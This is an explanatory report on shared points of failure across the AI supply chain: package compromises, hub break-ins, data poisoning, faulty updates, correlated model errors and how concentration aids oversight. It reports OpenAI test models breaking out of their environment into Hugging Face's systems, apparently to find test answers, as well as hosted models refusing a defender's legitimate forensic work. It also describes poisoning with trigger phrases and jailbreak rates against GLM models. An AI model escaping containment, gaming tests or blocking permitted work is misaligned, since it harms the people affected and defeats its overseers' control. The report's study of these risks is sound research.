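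According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to its systems from 24 to 30 March, so the break-in continued for days after PyPI withdrew the package. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but it told them only on 25 June, after a long review, that the intruder had downloaded their personal data. Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets. If those reports are right, the fault spread from a scanner to a gateway, then to a data supplier, and then to competing model developers.

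The attack was detected partly by luck. The malware had a bug that made it start copies of itself without limit, and FutureSearch credits this bug with making the attack visible. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer. Users sent PyPI thirteen reports, the first an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined both versions an hour and 12 minutes after that first report.

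Because PyPI controlled distribution centrally, it could stop the malicious versions from reaching anyone else with one action, whereas warning each user separately would have taken days. But it could not cancel the stolen passwords, which stayed valid until each victim replaced them. LiteLLM's makers paused all releases, then published a clean version on 30 March through a rebuilt release process.

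PyPI now recommends a "cooldown", in which a firm sets its computers not to install any package release less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the firm makes an exception for them. It also depends on somebody examining new releases in the meantime, because if everyone waited and nobody checked, the cooldown would only delay the malware.

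### A break-in at the main model hub

An attacker can gain more by compromising a hub than a single package, because people download so many different models and libraries from a hub. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the whole attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI has said that its models also used four accounts on four other services.

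The main worry for users of the hub was tampering. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of changes to public models or datasets. The company also checked its published software and found it clean. However, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents obtained permission to write to some of the company's systems, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets among the content the agents reached.

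In this incident, a common cause could have affected a very large number of deployments but affected almost none. It would add nothing to an estimate of β based only on completed failures. A supervisor should still count it, as aviation authorities count near misses, because someone with the same access who wanted to alter a popular model could have affected many more deployments.

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off access on 13 July. It then fixed the flaw in how it handled datasets, rebuilt the machines involved and replaced the credentials. One company could do all this quickly for everyone who uses the hub. Users had little to do beyond replacing their access tokens, which Hugging Face advised as a precaution.

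However, the hub's central position made outsiders dependent on its own account of the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after ending it, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. A bank that had downloaded a model that weekend could compare it with an older copy, if it had kept one. Otherwise it had to rely on Hugging Face's finding that nobody had tampered with the files.

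### Defects inherited from data, tokenizers and base models

Some faults are already in a component when a firm installs it. Restarting the system or reinstalling the same version does not fix them. The firm may also have no reason to look for them, since they can stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

Deliberate poisoning of training data is the best-studied example. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. A poisoned model would behave normally until a prompt contained the phrase, then produce gibberish.

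A hundred such documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data. If the number needed is roughly fixed, poisoning gets no harder as datasets grow, contrary to the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. The team found a similar pattern when it poisoned the examples used to adapt existing models.

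The 250 pages would be one in every 12 to 20 million that Common Crawl adds in a month, and an attacker would still have to get them past developers' filters. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that getting malicious content into a shared dataset can be cheap. Several popular image datasets were lists of links, and some of the linked domains had expired. The researchers calculated that about $60 would have bought an attacker enough of those domains to control 0.01% of the images in one such dataset.

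The 2025 experiment shows that dataset size alone is a poor defence against poisoning. It does not show that anybody has done serious damage by poisoning a leading model. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, tested a harmless effect, and used models far smaller than today's best. Later training may also weaken or remove a hidden behaviour. If a poisoned model became a popular base model, the trigger could carry over into every product built on it, although each firm's further training might weaken it to a different degree.

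Withdrawing a faulty dataset only partly repairs the damage, as an accidental defect in LAION-5B shows. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the list to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit behind it, withdrew the list within days and published a cleaned version the following August. Because LAION controlled the list, it could stop new downloads quickly, but it could not change copies that people had already made or models already trained on the images. The developers of those models would have had to retrain them.

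Tokenizers can pass on defects as well, usually by accident. A developer builds a tokenizer's vocabulary from one collection of text and may train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection and nearly absent from the second, the tokenizer assigns it a number of its own, but the model never learns what to do with that number. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found dozens of such strings in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared. The best known was SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user. When asked to repeat it, one GPT-3 model answered "distribute".

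Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, later found poorly trained vocabulary units across a wide range of models. Each does little harm because customers rarely type such strings, although someone who knows them could use them to make a system misbehave. The developer can protect all its customers at once by filtering the strings out of requests on its own servers, but people running a downloaded copy have to add the filter themselves. A proper fix requires changing the vocabulary and therefore part of the model, so in practice these defects tend to disappear only when users move to a new generation of models.

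### Updates that reach every customer at once

When a firm rents a model, the developer can change the model or the software around it without the firm doing anything. Developers repair most defects this way, but they also introduce new ones. The best-known case outside AI is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

Some updates cause outages. In July 2026, OpenAI changed the settings that direct traffic between its systems, and the new settings were incompatible with an internal service that handles logins and other functions. ChatGPT, Codex and the interface that businesses use to call OpenAI's models all produced errors during two separate periods in one night. OpenAI (2026) reported that another settings change, on 2 June, had overloaded a shared system and caused trouble in the same three products for a little over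 two hours. A firm whose own application used OpenAI's models, and whose staff planned to use ChatGPT by hand whenever that application failed, would have had trouble with both because they relied on the same internal systems.

Other updates leave the service running but change its answers. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Complaints spread, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The following month somebody at xAI (now SpaceXAI) altered the written instructions for Grok's replies on the social network X without authorisation. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" under posts about unrelated subjects. Teslarati quotes the company's statement that a single modification was responsible. Those few lines of text changed Grok's behaviour across the whole network, and removing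 them fixed the problem.

People notice an outage within minutes, but a model that answers slightly worse than it did last week may go undetected for much longer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts how three bugs in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of its answers in August and early September 2025. The bugs were intermittent and Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, so some users saw poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Engineers took weeks to understand the problem, though central control sped up the repair once they did.

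Firms can partly protect themselves. Developers often let business customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. Like pinning a software package, this guards against changes such as the GPT-4o update. It would not have helped with OpenAI's two configuration errors, which lay outside the model. Developers can also release an update to a small share of users first. If they spot a fault when only 1% of customers have the update, it never reaches the other 99%. This works well for crashes but much less well for subtle changes in behaviour, which may not show up in a small group.

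Firms that run their own copy of an open-weight model avoid all of this because nobody else can update it, but they also don't get repairs automatically. If a developer finds a serious flaw in a model that thousands of firms have downloaded, it can publish a corrected version, which each firm must then hear about, test and install.

### Loss of access by decision

A component can also become unavailable without breaking, when its supplier or a government restricts who may use it and for what. This happened to Hugging Face during its July break-in. Its staff needed to feed thousands of recorded attack commands to an AI model to reconstruct what the intruder had done. They first tried hosted models, but the suppliers' safety rules blocked the requests, because a defender's questions about an attack look much like an attacker's. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which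 refused a large part of the work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis still took hours instead of the usual days. The damage was slight, and it ended because a substitute was available and the staff could run it. The company does not consider the episode an argument against safety rules. It advises having a capable model tested and ready before an incident.

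The company that hosts the models is better placed than almost any other firm to follow that advice. The refusals would also tend to come when many firms need help at once. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, many victims may want to analyse malicious code in the same week, and a rule that blocks one of them is likely to block them all. The supplier's policy would then act as a common cause of failure, even if the model had no fault. If the supplier had a way to verify defenders, it could lift the block for all verified defenders at once.

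Governments can act on a larger scale. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order applied to the whole federal government at once, while private customers kept their access. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. The Pentagon, whose uses were harder to replace, had up to six months to phase Claude out. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order. That single ruling allowed all the agencies to return to Claude, but it could not make those that had already switched go back.

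Notice matters a great deal when a provider withdraws access to a model. Six months would be ample for a bank that needs three months to test a replacement. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, an AI programming tool, less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to look for capacity at other firms that hosted the same models, and some of its users could keep using Claude there only by paying Anthropic for access themselves.

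## Do models from different suppliers fail in the same way?

Often they do, at least when the failure is a wrong answer rather than an outage. Buying from several suppliers protects a firm against errors only if their models make different errors. Suppose a bank has two models read the same 1,000 loan applications, and each misreads 50. If the errors are independent, both models will misread only about two or three applications (0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 2.5), so comparing their answers exposes nearly all the mistakes. If both misread the same 50 in the same way, the comparison exposes none of the mistakes, and the bank may trust the answers more because the two models agreed.

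The beta factor applies to wrong answers as well as to breakdowns. Models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a server or software package, and similar training may be enough to cause this. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms with shared parts. Much of the research concerns hiring, where employers buy screening tools from a few vendors and the same person may apply to many of them.

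### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared algorithm can do harm without any outage or attack, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm hires the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

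Here is an example with invented numbers. One of three applicants is outstanding, and the other two are worth no more than their wages. A recruiter has a 50% chance of ranking the outstanding applicant first and otherwise ranks her last. The algorithm has a 70% chance of ranking her first. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
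| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her also falls, from 75% to 70%, because a second recruiter may spot her after the first has missed her, but a second firm using the same algorithm gets the same mistaken list. That chance would be highest, at 85%, if one firm used a recruiter and the other used the algorithm, but the firm with the recruiter would gain by switching.

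Under two conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate the recruiters are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though it leaves them worse off overall. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the first choice on either list is still better, on average, than the second choice on that list. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking. The researchers also assume that every employer values a given applicant equally, that applicants accept any offer, and that recruiters err independently. The last assumption is generous to human recruiters, who in reality share prejudices.

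The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough. In the example, sharing it beats using two recruiters once its chance of ranking her first exceeds 75%. The theorem's conditions also fail for some kinds of ranking error, and in one standard model sharing makes no difference. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. In a case with three applicants the loss is about 4%, and in a case with three firms the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem is still a useful warning that a regulator cannot add up firms' own test results and assume that the whole market has improved.

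### When every system rejects the same person

Applicants face a different risk. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the name outcome homogenisation to the situation in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. They measure it as a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems, and their product is the share of people they would all fail if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 is consistent with independence, and a higher ratio means the systems fail the same people more often than independent systems would. Dividing by this product matters because inaccurate systems will all fail some people even if they have nothing in common.

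The team then tested whether shared components raise the ratio. They trained sets of small models to make different predictions about the same people, using German credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

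Tests of whether sharing a base model makes models fail alike gave mixed results. In one test, models had to say whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed more alike than models adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI base model, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up the same quirks because they had seen only the celebrity photographs, while CLIP had learned from a far wider range of images. In tests on both images and text, adapted models failed more alike when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small final part than when they adjusted all of it. A bank that retrains a popular model thoroughly may therefore inherit fewer of its errors than one that barely changes it, although the models tested were tiny by today's standards.

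A follow-up study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023), compared commercial services that classify text, images and speech. All the services misclassified some of the same inputs. When one service improved, the gains were mostly on inputs that another already classified correctly, so the number that every service got wrong rarely fell.

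*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. On average, its models declined to recommend the applicant in 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. Four independent decisions at the average rate would produce about 3% (0.418⁴), so H is a little over 3. This figure is rough because people chose positions with different rejection rates. The study's headline result, that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were rejected from all ten, describes only about 21 of 522 people.

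For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Of the fictitious applicants who applied twice, 58.2% heard from neither employer. Independent decisions would have produced 57.7%, so H was 1.01. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from having a single vendor. The comparison is less convincing because the economists had made their CVs equally appealing, which left employers few weak applicants to agree on rejecting. Real applicants differ in quality, so even separate tests would presumably reject some of them repeatedly. The study has no independent measure of the applicants' quality, so it can show that rejections cluster but not how many of them were mistakes.

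The researchers also ran 939 people through 495 pymetrics models, and everyone passed at least 52. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation included only jobs related to those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### What 350 language models get wrong together

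The pymetrics models all came from one supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models from many suppliers, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, the study counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excluded questions that both got right because good models automatically agree on those.

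On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42% and the chance rate was 13%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance. One model from Google and another from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

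Models from the same company agreed more than others, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6). A bank that buys the two best models may therefore get a pair whose errors overlap more than those of the best model and a mediocre one.

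Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all of them alike. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate agreement, since models that all gave the right answer would be counted as agreeing on a wrong one. This would affect the most accurate models most, so part of the accuracy effect may come from these mistakes. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

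Nobody has settled why models from different suppliers make similar mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, notes that most leading models are trained on the same large public sources, such as Common Crawl. It also cites work that attributes the similarity to a later stage of training, in which developers use human ratings to steer models towards preferred answers. Models trained on other models' output, as SmolLM3 was indirectly on Llama's, may also pick up those models' mistakes.

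### Fewer interviews or fewer jobs

Kim and colleagues also tested how these shared errors would affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that were filling the same kind of job and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but far more than independent choices would have. Some of those applicants were probably just unsuited to the job.

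*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that counting interviews rather than jobs exaggerates the harm from sharing an algorithm. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 theorem.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. The number of algorithms may change who those ten are, but Hedden and Raghavan find no general reason to expect a shared algorithm to shut out a particular race or sex more often. They accept that several algorithms together capture more information than one algorithm that is as good as each of them, but say a single system combining them could do as well.

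The argument is persuasive for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. It applies less easily to loans or bank accounts, because a bank that turns one customer away need not accept another instead.

A second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each, supports part of this defence. When every firm used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than when firms used different models. But people who got offers tended to get several and could choose the employer they preferred. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, evidently because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

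### How many opinions a panel of models provides

Shared errors are a bigger problem when one model checks another's work, as firms increasingly have them do. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. This overrating was especially strong for models from the same company. The judge also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

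Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the panel worth only about 3.5 independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the standard formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) gives the same figure, 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

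Switching to a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judging model, from two vendors, and found that their errors were correlated too. The data cannot show whether this happened because the models had similar training or because the human raters followed conventions that nobody had told the models about.

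A firm can measure the overlap by running both of its models on cases with known answers, much as Hossain and colleagues recommend. If the errors of the two loan-reading models had a correlation of 0.21, both would misread the same 12 or so applications out of 1,000, instead of the two or three expected under independence, so H would be about 5. The second model would still expose most of the first one's mistakes.

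### Similar models in financial markets

Traders who make the same mistake can move a market price. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what remained. The more capable two models were, the more alike their remaining trades were. Having the same developer made no detectable difference, but seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

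Adding traders cannot remove this kind of similarity. If N traders have an average correlation of ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, however many models were added.

Whether this does harm depends on the accuracy of the traders' information. In simulated markets with accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value of the asset was 25–30% too high. In all-AI markets, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly measures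 how readily they follow instructions. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of suppliers would have produced smaller errors.

Other simulations suggest that the type of AI matters at least as much as who supplies it. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, describes a simulated run on an investment fund. Thirty AI investors each decided whether to withdraw their money, and those who stayed lost out if too many others left. Some were Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. When the fund carried a risk of default, these algorithms all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive and staying would have paid better. Each default during training made staying look worse, and once an algorithm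 stopped staying, it had little chance to learn that staying usually paid.

The language-model investors did not withdraw from a strong fund. When the fund was in middling health and the best choice depended on what others would do, some withdrew and others stayed. *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the article, reports that these investors were all the same DeepSeek model, with identical instructions and randomness set to zero. Tiny numerical differences between runs were apparently enough to lead the model to reason differently. Sharing a model therefore does not guarantee the same decision, at least when a question has more than one defensible answer. The investors acted more alike once each received slightly different private information about the fund, which gave them a firmer basis for guessing what the others would do. Because the experiment used only one language model, it cannot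 show how models from rival suppliers would behave together.

### Why a second supplier still helps in an outage

A second supplier can protect a firm against outages even if its model makes the same mistakes as the first, because the two models can run in separate data centres under separate management. If each supplier is down for 1% of the year and their outages are independent, a firm that can switch instantly has no working model for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours if it relies on one supplier. The disruption figures for early 2026 suggest that major outages at different developers seldom coincide. Similarity between the models even helps here, because the firm needs less rewriting and testing to replace one with the other.

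The same holds for hiring tools. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 were using HireVue's algorithms in 2023, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long outage at the vendor could delay hiring at thousands of employers. An employer with a second vendor ready could keep screening applicants, even if that vendor rejected largely the same people. The employer would still need to check that the two vendors don't share a cloud region or a gateway.

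## Why might concentration make AI easier to oversee?

A bank can protect itself against outages by adding a second supplier, but it can do little about a flaw in either supplier's model. The supplier can often fix the flaw for all its customers at once. This is one of four arguments for overseeing AI at shared components. The others are that a supervisor has fewer organisations to inspect, that a supplier can see misuse across its whole customer base, and that it can refuse to serve people who do harm.

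### Inspection and repair

The map by Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers and grew to about 9,700 linked organisations. A team that could inspect 40 organisations a year would cover all 36 providers every year, but would need more than 240 years to cover the whole map. This comparison somewhat overstates how much concentration helps oversight, because the 9,700 include investors, universities and public bodies that no AI supervisor would want to inspect.

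Governments already test the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked their hacking abilities since 2023. In the United States, CAISI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, examined Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. One test was for agent hijacking, in which an outsider gets an AI agent to follow the outsider's instructions instead of the user's. No publicly available attack succeeded. Under more persistent attack, the model seemed to resist longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as American closed ones. Any firm considering GLM-5.2 can use these results instead of repeating the tests. But the tests cover only the model, so they wouldn't reveal, for example, that a bank had connected it to a payment system with careless permissions.

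When a model runs on its developer's servers, a single fix can reach a very large number of people. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI says it took about a day to return them to the earlier version, and they didn't have to install anything.

Software on people's own machines takes longer to repair than software on the developer's servers, and attackers can exploit the delay. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix before the fix reaches users. The AI model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the original flaws and built attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A developer that repairs a model on its own servers avoids this problem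 because attackers cannot study the repair before it takes effect, an advantage that developers of open-weight models lack.

### Watching for misuse and refusing service

A supplier can also compare what many customers are doing. According to the website Virtual Uncle, Anthropic published a report in June 2026 analysing 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over roughly the previous year. Anthropic classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. No victim could have compiled this analysis, since each sees only the attacks on itself. The figure does not show how much misuse Anthropic missed or how many of the bans were mistakes.

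The best example of refusing service also comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It instead gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

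A supplier's refusal to serve a customer has little effect if the customer can easily go elsewhere. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) note in *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock make it easier to switch between models. Fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switch provider each year, however, so a cloud company's refusal would be much harder to get around than a model developer's. But customers who cannot leave a supplier also suffer most when it fails, so a supervisor who wants strong leverage over a supplier has to accept more damaging outages.

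In all of these examples except the government tests, a company acted on its own initiative. They show what a supplier can do, but a regulator gains the same power only if it can order the supplier to act. That depends on the regulator's legal powers and the supplier's location. Sim and colleagues put Britain's share of global cloud demand at about 3%, which limits how far Britain can shape that market alone.

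### Four properties that make chips governable

The best-known theory of why some parts of the AI stack are easier to govern than others concerns hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make computing power a good point of intervention:

- It is detectable, because training or running leading models on a large scale often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
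- It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that authorities can keep out of someone's hands.
- It is quantifiable, because people can measure, report and verify amounts of computation.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies dominating several of the key steps.

They argue that these properties help governments see what developers are doing, influence which systems get built, and enforce rules. They do not expect the same of the rest of the stack, because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and copying them leaves no less for others. The table applies their test to the components that most deployments share.

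| Component | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, in large numbers | Yes | Yes | Very |
| Rented base model | Yes, by the developer | Yes, while its parameters stay secret | Yes, from the developer's records | Moderately |
| Open-weight base model | Only where a hosting company runs it | Not after release | Downloads only | A few model families |
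| Tokenizer | Only with its model | Only with its model | Only with its model | Roughly as its model |
| Training dataset | Only if the developer discloses it | New copies only | Size, but not influence | Heavy reliance on Common Crawl |
| Open-source framework | From each firm's own records | New downloads only | Downloads only | Unknown |

Rented models come closest to chips in ease of oversight, because customers never receive a copy. That advantage would disappear if somebody stole or leaked the parameters. The rented-model market is also less concentrated than chipmaking. The machines that print the most advanced chips have an HHI of 1, the value for a monopoly, because a single company makes them. Akimitsu puts the HHI for the use of leading models at about 0.115, equivalent to roughly nine equal suppliers, which is still a manageable number to supervise.

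Tokenizers offer no separate means of control, because a supervisor who can reach the model can also reach its tokenizer. Datasets are easy to measure, but their size is a poor basis for judging them, as the experiment with 250 poisoned documents showed. Whoever runs the store or registry that distributes a framework can stop new downloads, as PyPI did with LiteLLM, but installed copies keep working.

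Excludability matters mainly for refusing service. A supervisor can inspect a component without being able to stop anyone from using it, and open components are often the easiest to inspect because anyone can get an exact copy. A ban would therefore be hard to enforce through the open-source frameworks and open-weight models in the table, but inspecting them may be a good way to find faults.

### Observing a network and cutting people off

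Akimitsu summarises a 2019 distinction by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman between two ways a state can exploit a network hub under its jurisdiction. It can gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny an adversary access, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, has served both purposes. American officials obtained its records to trace terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European Union sanctions.

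An AI supplier can monitor accounts to learn how people misuse its models, and ban accounts to stop them. These two aims can conflict, because the supplier learns nothing more from a customer who has left. A banned user may open another account under a false name, or download a model and run it where no supplier can watch. A supervisor who wants to learn how attackers work might sometimes prefer to leave an account open for a while, but only if the user could do little harm in the meantime.

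Farrell and Newman wrote about states that use networks against each other, so their scheme doesn't really cover inspection and repair. When a supervisor inspects or repairs a component, both the supervisor and nearly all users want the component to work. Observation and refusal are more contentious because they can be used against the people who depend on the component.

### Open-weight models and the length of the lag

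Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can refuse them access to it, and its developer cannot enforce safety rules on their copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison, but SaferAI's result for the earlier GLM model also suggests weak safeguards.

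How much this weakens suppliers' control depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a restriction, because that is how long this level of ability was available only from companies that could turn customers away.

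Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than they are on average. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across all abilities, as of May. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

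The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make some of the shorter estimates too short.

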